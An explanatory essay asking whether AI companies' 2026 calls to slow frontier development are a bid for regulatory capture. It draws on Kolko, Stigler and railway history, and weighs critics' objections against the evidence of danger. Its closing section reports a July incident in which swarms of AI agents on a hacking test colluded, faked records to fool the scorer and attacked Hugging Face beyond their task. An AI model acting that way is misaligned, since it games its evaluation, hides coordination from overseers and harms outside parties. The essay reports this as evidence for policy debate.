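# Are AI companies' calls to slow down a bid for regulatory capture? The evidence from railways, meatpacking and AI policy

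## The companies' requests and the charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026, and again at the end of November, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for AI development to slow down and for governments to regulate it. The companies were Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which joined the September request. All four are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models.

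Companies seldom ask governments to restrain them. When AI companies did, critics offered an old explanation, that large firms welcome regulation when it burdens smaller competitors more than it burdens them. This is usually called regulatory capture. The best-known historical case for it comes from Gabriel Kolko, a left-wing historian who argued in the 1960s that American big business had itself sought the federal rules that textbooks credit with restraining it. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the AI companies asked for and on what "capture" means, since people use the word in several senses.

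### The September requests

The idea of a slowdown predates the chief executives' September statements. In June, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make tests for the most serious risks mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

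Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. By pacing, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, meant limiting the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping training, so that developers have time to make their models safe and outsiders have time to confirm it. He gave two reasons, the growing part that AI plays in building its own successors and a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. His plan had three steps:

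1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
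3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company that slows down wants to know that its rivals have slowed down too. A single company can admit evaluators on its own, but a coordinated pace also binds its rivals, and Amodei presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Defenders can read this as an ordinary collective action problem, in which each company would like to be careful but would fall behind if it were careful alone, while critics can read it as market leaders asking for a guarantee that they will stay in the lead. Amodei noted in the same essay that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

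The other three companies came out in support within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. US Eastern time and that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, quoted it an hour later with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, followed at 7 p.m., saying that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. His reservation was fair, since the three men had endorsed a direction but no particular rule. By the end of the night David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, had raised the charge of regulatory capture.

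### The statements of 30 November

Eleven weeks later Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part newsletter commentary, went through what each would demand:

1. Under the risk assessment requirement, a developer would assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and not only before release. A model can go wrong, or fall into a thief's hands, without ever going on sale. The developer would also disclose serious incidents.
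2. Under testing and auditing, government agencies or third parties with a government licence would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release and could also block a training run inside the company. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process, so that officials could not take such decisions arbitrarily or in secret.
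3. Embedded evaluators, the first step of the September plan, would become a legal duty. The model is bank supervision, where examiners work on the bank's premises.
4. A "speed limit" would apply to recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models build better AI models, which then build better ones still. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to help build the next.
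5. Pacing itself would work through capability thresholds. A qualified agency would stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most concrete of these requests. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and competition. In September Amodei had also floated a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now preferred capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down.

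Parekh observes that thresholds, combined with a power to block training, come close to a licence to train, and licensing is among the oldest ways of keeping newcomers out of a trade. Three other features of the outline point away from capture, or at least complicate the charge. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Federal law would serve mainly as a floor, leaving the states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Compliance would also give no protection from lawsuits. Amodei wrote that AI companies should remain liable for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An industry that writes its own law usually asks for federal rules that override stricter state laws and for compliance to protect it from lawsuits.

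OpenAI published a looser statement the same day, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It contains two principles. The first is that developers should keep to shared limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold.

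OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word or fragment of a word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the continuations that actually came. A score of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score means a better predictor. A single number appeals to a regulator because it is hard to dispute. But perplexity measures prediction, so a regulator setting a threshold for danger would also need to know which scores correspond to which risks.

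Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but without a number or anyone to enforce it, the proposal could end up meaning very little.

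The two companies asked for different things. Amodei wanted Congress to pass a law and an agency to enforce it. Altman and Brockman wanted frontier developers to agree among themselves, so that the cautious ones would not fall behind, and they left the role of government open. A binding law can keep rivals out of a market, while an agreement among the leading firms to hold back raises the older worry of a cartel. Either could reduce competition, and Altman and Brockman acknowledged in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

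Leaders at other companies made similar appeals that week. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI, and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, saw "no path forward without regulation".

### US law in early December 2026

None of this had become law by 2 December, when VandeHei and Allen found no new statutes and no real enforcement since Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, though. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains that Republicans in Congress had done little because they were following President Trump, who had dismissed the calls for regulation.

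In mid-September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Preemption is the point on which the draft and Amodei's later outline conflict most directly.

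State law therefore mattered more than federal law. In 2025 California had enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York had a similar measure. Trump had signed an order meant to curtail such laws, but the states kept legislating. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and were due to take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need Trump's signature.

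### What "regulatory capture" means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation towards its interests and away from the public's. Both parts of this definition must hold. If a company presses for a law that suits it and the public also gains, the company has lobbied successfully, but this is not regulatory capture. A selfish motive alone satisfies neither part, which is easy to forget in an argument about motives.

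In practice people use the phrase for three different things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

An industry can win over an agency that a legislature created to restrain it. The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). A scandal or a popular movement produces a new commission, which starts out with energy and public support. The public then loses interest, but the industry stays interested because its profits depend on what the commission decides. The commission relies on the industry for information and often for staff, and comes to see the industry's health as its own responsibility. After some decades, it protects the firms it once policed. To establish this kind of capture, one would compare an agency's early decisions with its later ones.

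An industry can also shape the law from the start. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. He listed what they can get from the state: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices. An agency created this way does what the industry wanted from its first day. The relevant evidence is therefore who asked for each clause of the statute, who opposed it, and who expected to gain.

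Companies hire lobbyists to talk to legislators, as do trade unions, churches and environmental groups. Lobbying is an attempt to influence a law, and it may fail or may correct a drafting error. A record of spending on lobbyists shows only that a company cares about a bill.

No federal agency yet has the power to license or stop frontier training, so the industry cannot have captured one. The charge against the AI companies must therefore be that they are shaping the law from the start. A future agency could still be captured in the way Bernstein described, and a reader could fear that while believing everything Amodei wrote. The charge is hard to test because it concerns a statute that does not exist, but one can examine the text of the proposals, the conduct of the people making them, and how similar requests turned out in the past.

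An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that new firms must bear and that protects incumbents. Some barriers limit the number of firms directly, such as a licence that officials grant to only a fixed number. Others are costs that are the same for every firm but take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a compulsory audit costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan concerns this second kind of barrier.

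Economists have disagreed about whether such a cost is a barrier to entry. Stigler counted only costs that an entrant pays and an incumbent does not, which excludes an audit that every firm must buy. Joe Bain, whose *Barriers to New Competition* (1956) started the modern discussion, counted any condition that lets established firms keep their prices high without attracting newcomers, which can easily include an expensive audit. Bain's broader definition matters for the AI dispute because the worry there is about who will be left in the market. Even under that definition, the size of the barrier depends on which firms the rule covers. An audit required only of frontier developers costs a small start-up nothing until it approaches the frontier.

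### Kolko's thesis

Gabriel Kolko (1932–2014) belonged to the American New Left and taught for most of his career at York University in Toronto. Two of his books supply the historical side of the argument. *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) covers the federal regulation of industry and banking from 1900 to 1916, the heart of the Progressive Era, and *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) covers the railways from 1877 to 1916. Kolko thought most historians of the time had the story nearly backwards when they described those years as a contest in which farmers, small merchants and middle-class reformers used the government to restrain the great corporations.

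Kolko argues that competition was growing around 1900, and that big business turned to Washington because its private attempts to end price wars were failing. Railways formed pools, which were agreements to fix rates and divide traffic or revenue. These did not last, because no court would enforce them and each member could gain by quietly cutting its rates below the agreed level. Manufacturers merged, hoping that one giant company could set prices for a whole industry, but this did not work for long either, because new firms could profitably undercut a giant that kept its prices high. In his account, a federal law could bind every firm in the industry, including those that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. It could also shield business from the state legislatures, which were often more hostile and passed laws that differed from one state to the next.

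This explains the odd title of the earlier book. Kolko argued that conservatism triumphed in the Progressive Era, since the reforms preserved the existing distribution of wealth and power. His argument also explains why a socialist's books found so many readers on the free-market right. If big business needed the state to escape competition, a libertarian could conclude that the answer was less government, though Kolko did not.

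He called the resulting system political capitalism, in which business uses political means to make its markets stable and predictable and to keep itself secure. By stability he meant freedom from destructive price competition and violent swings in trade, by predictability the ability to plan ahead under known rules, and by security protection from the political attacks that a democracy always makes possible.

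Other writers use the same term differently. In *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, Morozov (2026) traces it to the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for profits secured through political power. The sociologist Dylan Riley and the historian Robert Brenner revived it in 2022 to describe an economy in which firms increasingly live off tax cuts, subsidies and cheap public money. Kolko's businessmen instead wanted order from the state, which is what critics say the AI companies want now.

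Kolko's version of the charge is more specific than the complaint that big companies want to crush small ones. It predicts that firms will ask for federal rules when private restraint has failed and when something worse threatens from elsewhere in politics. Parts of the AI story fit. Amodei says that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that companies need the government's help to coordinate. As Berkowitz noted in September, publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Kolko would have counted that as a search for security. His account fits less well on state law. The corporations he studied valued federal law partly because it could displace state law, whereas Amodei asks Congress to leave the states free to go further.

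Hardly anyone denies that business influenced the regulation of the Progressive Era. Kolko went further, claiming that big business wanted the regulation, that it did so because it was failing to contain competition, and that it largely got what it wanted. Historians have disputed each of these claims. Even if all of them were true, they would only be grounds for suspicion when an industry's leaders ask for regulation, not proof of what the leaders of a different industry wanted a century later.

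### Where the three positions part

Critics such as Sacks hold that the companies are seeking rules that large developers can afford and start-ups cannot, and that talk of danger helps win support for those rules. Amodei and those who believe him hold that the danger is real, that the warnings are sincere, and that no company can slow down alone for long. A third view is that the companies' motives matter little and the rules should be judged by what they would do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to this view when he agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom and then asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

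Much of the disagreement is about facts. The precedent is much weaker if the railways and the large meatpackers did not get the regulation they wanted, or if they got it and their smaller rivals did not suffer. Even if they did get it and their rivals suffered, the precedent may not apply to rules that cover only AI development near the frontier. That depends on whether such rules would keep out new developers or the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A joint slowdown needs a separate test, because companies that agree to hold back might profit as the members of a pool hoped to, by spending less on the race while keeping their customers. A company that sincerely fears its own product should sometimes support rules that cost it money and give it no advantage over anyone. That support ought to appear in its lobbying record.

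## The case that the calls protect the companies' market position

Economists worked out most of the critics' case long before there was an AI industry. They explained why a few large firms tend to get the regulation they want, and how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. The argument about AI depends on the second claim, which is less obvious. Both claims can be true even if the firm's leaders aren't lying about danger.

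### Why a few firms can outbid the public

In a 1971 article, Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. Politicians supply it in return for votes and money, and an industry can offer both. The people who would pay for the regulation through higher prices could outvote the industry, but few of them have any reason to try. Suppose that each year a rule costs 100 million households $5 each and brings five firms $100 million each. Each firm would have far more reason to hire lawyers to support the rule than any household would have to study it.

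The number of firms matters for a similar reason. A firm that lobbies alone pays the whole bill, while the rest of the industry shares the benefit. In an industry of ten thousand firms, each will wait for another to pay, but when there are only four or five, a firm's own share of the benefit may be worth the expense. Frontier AI fits the second case about as well as any industry could.

Stigler also explained that an industry with political influence would usually rather control entry than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who share it until little is left for anyone. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines under a 1938 act and had not let in one new trunk line (a big long-distance carrier). The airlines had helped to create the Board, since their trade association lobbied for the act. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column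 in The Alpena News, uses the same case but presents it as an industry taking over its enforcers rather than helping to create them. The Board could turn away a newcomer even if its planes were safe. Amodei's outline sets no limit on the number of developers, though an agency with the power to block training runs could come to use that power to limit their number.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, because lighter trucks took less of their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where more farms had trucks, and where railway hauls were long and trucks therefore threatened the railways less. They were also higher where the roads were better, as we would expect if legislatures were simply trying to protect their roads.

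The theory allows for smaller firms to prevail over the largest. Stigler noted that small firms often have more influence over a regulated industry than over an unregulated one, because legislators consider the number of firms and votes as well as sales. In AI, the opposing side includes venture capitalists who back smaller companies, rather than just a scattered public. These investors are also few, rich and well organised, and some have worked in the White House. Expertise may favour the largest developers more reliably than money does. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that AI incumbents often write their own regulation, since lawmakers who lack technical knowledge turn to the firms that have it.

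### How a costly rule can pay

Steven Salop and David Scheffman named the second idea in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). They contrasted it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail, then tries to recoup the loss. That is expensive, and the rivals may hold out. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival stays in business. Rivals with higher costs must charge more or sell less, so the leader can raise its own price. The economist Oliver Williamson had described an example in 1968, in which large, mechanised coal companies could gain from a high industry-wide wage because small mines needed more labour per ton.

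In an example with invented numbers, a leading company and a small rival sell the same product at a price of 20. A new rule adds 1 to the leader's cost per unit and 5 to the rival's, and the price rises by 2.

| | Leader before | Leader after | Small rival before | Small rival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Profit per unit | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
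| Units sold | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Total profit | 800 | 900 | 60 | 0 |

The leader can truthfully complain that the rule has raised its costs, but it still earns 100 more than before because the price rose by more than its cost per unit. It could lose some customers and still gain, since at a profit of 9 per unit it needs to sell only 89 units to beat its old profit.

A fixed cost can produce the same figures. If every firm must buy an audit for 100, the audit costs the leader 1 per unit and the rival 5. But critics usually leave out that a fixed cost does not change the cost of making one more unit, so it gives the rival no immediate reason to raise its price. Prices rise only if some rivals leave the market or others decide not to enter. A compliance bill therefore helps the leader only if it falls on firms that would have competed with the leader.

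If the rule exempts the rival, the result is the opposite. Say the leader's unit cost still rises by 1 but the price rises by only 0.5. The leader's profit falls to 750 and the rival's rises to 70. Amodei's defence is that his proposals work like this. He said in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms with low revenue or small training budgets, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

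The example also leaves out the rule's purpose. If the rule prevented harm worth more than the extra 2 that customers pay, the public would gain as well as the leader, and the rule would not be a case of capture.

### David Sacks's argument

David Sacks has made this charge for more than a year, though his focus has shifted from Anthropic's intentions to the effects of its actions. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025, as the White House's AI adviser, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation. By the following spring, he allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but he still called the result regulatory capture because it "plays into the hands of the big companies" and creates obstacles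 that new entrants cannot overcome, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog.

The later version is stronger because it would hold even if Amodei were proven to mean every word. But it also applies to almost any expensive rule, since rich firms can bear the expense more easily, and that includes rules nearly everyone wants to keep. Kahn makes this point with San Francisco's restaurants. Chains probably find the health code easier to follow than family businesses do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The analogy has limits, because opening a restaurant takes far less money than competing in AI, which can require billions of dollars of chips.

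Sacks gave his most specific economic argument in reply to Amodei's proposals of 30 November. VandeHei and Allen quote him as calling the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells only one family of models. He wrote that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If every model needs its own assessment, a small company could need more assessments as well as having less money to pay for them. A laboratory with one model can spread the cost over all its customers, while a supplier that adapts a model separately for each of 200 clients might need 200 assessments.

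The argument then depends on whether the rules would cover that supplier. Sacks partly concedes this. In October he wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that the bill's compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount of calculation used in training, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That objection is much narrower than the talk of fear-mongering suggests, and better drafting might resolve it.

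Sacks's argument about open-weight models would be harder to settle that way. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that they keep on their own computers, and a capable model that anyone can download for free limits what they can charge. In July Sacks objected to proposals to treat Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said American companies had built on those models, and named the coding company Cursor and the start-up Thinking Machines, which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He concluded that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

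A month later Sacks described how restrictions might arrive. An industry-run body would first oversee voluntary standards and pre-release tests, which would later become compulsory. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that he called this a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The worry is reasonable, because open-weight developers could not comply with some safety rules however much they spent. A company that runs its own model can watch how customers use it and switch it off, but a company that has published the model can do neither. A law requiring that kind of control would amount to a ban on open weights.

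Sacks has also asked why the companies need the government at all. The headline of Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summarizes his answer as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". He argues that Amodei can slow Anthropic down tomorrow if he thinks the pace is dangerous. On this view, a company that waits for a law must want to slow others down. Companies can slow down alone, at least briefly. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company in July, and Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But during a year-long delay, customers could leave for a rival that had not stopped. Both a company that feared the danger and one that wanted to hold back its rivals would therefore ask for a common rule.

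This argument rests on a judgement that the danger is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, the rules would bring costs and very little benefit, leaving the public worse off. But in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he makes an exception for Anthropic's Mythos model, which he describes as "at the level of a cyber weapon". That view is hard to reconcile with the claim that an independent test before release has no public purpose.

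### Carney and the libertarian use of Kolko

Timothy Carney, a columnist at the *Washington Examiner*, agrees that the big AI companies are seeking regulation for their own benefit, but he rejects the term "regulatory capture". The term suggests that the public built a regulator and industry later took it over. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that no capture is necessary when big business "has custody, as the father of the regulations". He prefers to call it robbery. A week earlier, Carney (2026), in *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation*, had mocked the assumption that big business always wants the government to leave it alone. His objection to the word "capture" is fair if it means only the slow decline of an honest agency, as Bernstein described. The objection is weaker against Stigler, who thought that industries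 commonly helped shape their regulation from the beginning.

Carney's argument goes back to Kolko, by a route that Kolko disliked. In the mid-1960s the economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted to abolish the state, was looking for allies on the anti-war left. He found evidence in Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* for his existing belief that monopoly depends on government, and he used the book in his essay "Left and Right: The Prospects for Liberty" (1965). In 1972 he and the historian Ronald Radosh, who was then on the left, edited *A New History of Leviathan*, a collection on business and the growth of the American state.

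Roy Childs, a young libertarian writer, gave the argument its most influential short form in "Big Business and the Rise of American Statism", which the magazine *Reason* published in 1971. Childs took the facts largely from Kolko but concluded that the free market had been working until the government interfered with it. *Reason* has kept to the theme, and in June 2026 it ran an article under the title *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!*

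Carney brought the story to a wider conservative readership in *The Big Ripoff* (2006) and added newer cases, including Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, which supported federal regulation of tobacco while its main competitors opposed it. Limits on advertising favor a company whose brand is already well known. The case is a very good example of raising rivals' costs, though such limits may both protect Philip Morris's market share and reduce smoking.

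Kolko rejected these libertarian readers. He told them that he had been a socialist all his life, that his books were attacks on capitalism, and that if a truly free market ever existed he would favour abolishing it. Rothbard and Childs thought business would lose its privileges if government lost the power to grant them, but Kolko thought business dominated government because it dominated the economy, so removing the agencies would leave business just as powerful. A reader can therefore accept all of Kolko's history without concluding that AI companies should go unregulated.

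Libertarians have applied their tradition's argument to the AI dispute, though they don't always cite Kolko. Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture* quotes Rothbard on "partnerships" between government and favoured firms, and calls such partnerships a defining feature of the Progressive Era. It treats Anthropic's warnings as marketing that invites the state to tilt the market. It also grants that Amodei truly believes AI may threaten humanity's existence, so on this account someone can sincerely ask for policies that "stand to make them a lot of money".

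The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is awkward for the same article's argument. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons, and in June a directive barred foreign nationals from using its newest models. The Mises Wire article describes this as what usually happens to businesses that invite government involvement. That may be so, but if favours from Washington count as proof of collusion and punishments as proof that collusion backfires, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the theory.

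### Aidan Gomez's argument

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a few dominant companies writing the safety standards while also deciding how fast the technology moves. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which appeared the day after Amodei's September essay, he calls this arrangement "a cartel by any other name". His case owes little to libertarianism, since he agrees that "AI needs guardrails".

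One of the two precedents Gomez gives for this is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on capital. It gave official status to three rating agencies, which were paid by the companies that issued the bonds, and published no criteria by which another firm could earn the same status. The Commission later admitted four more firms, but mergers absorbed them, and twenty-five years after the rule there were again only three. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. However, the barrier protected the rating agencies, not the companies they rated. The precedent is therefore a good warning that licensed AI evaluators could become a small group that faces little competition and depends on its clients, but it is weaker evidence that evaluation would keep new AI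 developers out.

His European example is closer to the AI case. In 1985 car manufacturers obtained an exemption from competition law that let them control who sold and serviced their cars. They had argued that modern vehicles were complex and that safety depended on qualified dealers. The incumbents themselves used safety to justify restraining trade, as Gomez accuses the AI companies of trying to do.

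Others have also used the word "cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the companies want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that such fierce competitors could maintain a cartel. A financial version of the charge is that companies spending huge sums on chips and data centres would like to spend less without falling behind.

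### What the accusers stand to gain

Several of the critics have money at stake too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and PYMNTS lists Uber, SpaceX, Palantir and Airbnb among his firm's early investments. The firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Fortune (2025). Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found it hypocritical for a technology investor with a government post to complain about regulatory capture. An investor in start-ups gains if compliance stays cheap, just as an established laboratory may gain if it becomes expensive. The investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast in August that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it, and the claim is weak evidence because it is second-hand and comes from an interested party.

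Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. In April 2026 his company, Cohere, agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, which would create a company worth about $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Cohere sells itself to governments that do not want to depend on American AI, and its pitch, Fortune reports, is to "back champions and not spread our bets". A national champion also gets favourable treatment from the state. Gomez may well be right about who should write the rules, but Cohere would do better if Anthropic and OpenAI did not write them.

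## The case that the danger is real and the warnings sincere

People who believe Amodei and Altman usually start with what AI systems did in the summer of 2026, because outsiders can check that more easily than anyone's motives. Amodei based the September essay on two developments: AI was speeding up the building of new AI, and a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) had attacked an outside company.

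### AI that builds AI

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than the AI industry. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Amodei thinks the early stages have arrived. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. In June Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because writing code is only part of research, and a company whose code comes mostly from machines may still wait months for an experiment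 to finish.

Speed alone might make AI development dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that new models arrive 12 months apart and that researchers need 6 months to find out how a model misbehaves and correct it. If each model cuts the time to the next by a third, the next two gaps are 8 months and just over 5. From then on, researchers are still studying one model when the next arrives, and they fall further behind each time. Pacing would solve this by spacing the models out. Researchers would also keep up if AI sped up safety research just as much, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against badly built AI.

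Critics can fairly ask why Amodei didn't want a slowdown sooner. He replies that a pause in 2023, when an open letter proposed one, would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

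Amodei's requests became stricter in steps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that Anthropic had at first backed only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed them. By June he wanted binding tests like those for aircraft. Yet as recently as January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian states would carry on. The timing fits the defence that he changed his mind when the evidence changed. It also fits a commercial motive, because a slowdown is worth more to the company in front and Anthropic's position was improving over the same period. By September, as Karpf points out, it was beating OpenAI and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

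### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The fullest outside account of the attack on it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

On 8 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in a system they all used to install software, and turned that system into a message board.

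About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way, so they tried to fool it. Some tried to fake their own records. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. By 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Axios names Modal Labs as a second outside victim.

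METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read transcripts too long for people to read themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. There is little dispute about the main facts, though, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. A law that required testing only for models about to go on sale would not have covered it.

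In METR's account, the agents deceived, cooperated and broke into another company's computers to get a passing score. Nothing in the account suggests that they were trying to harm anyone. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay gives no calculation to support this forecast. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

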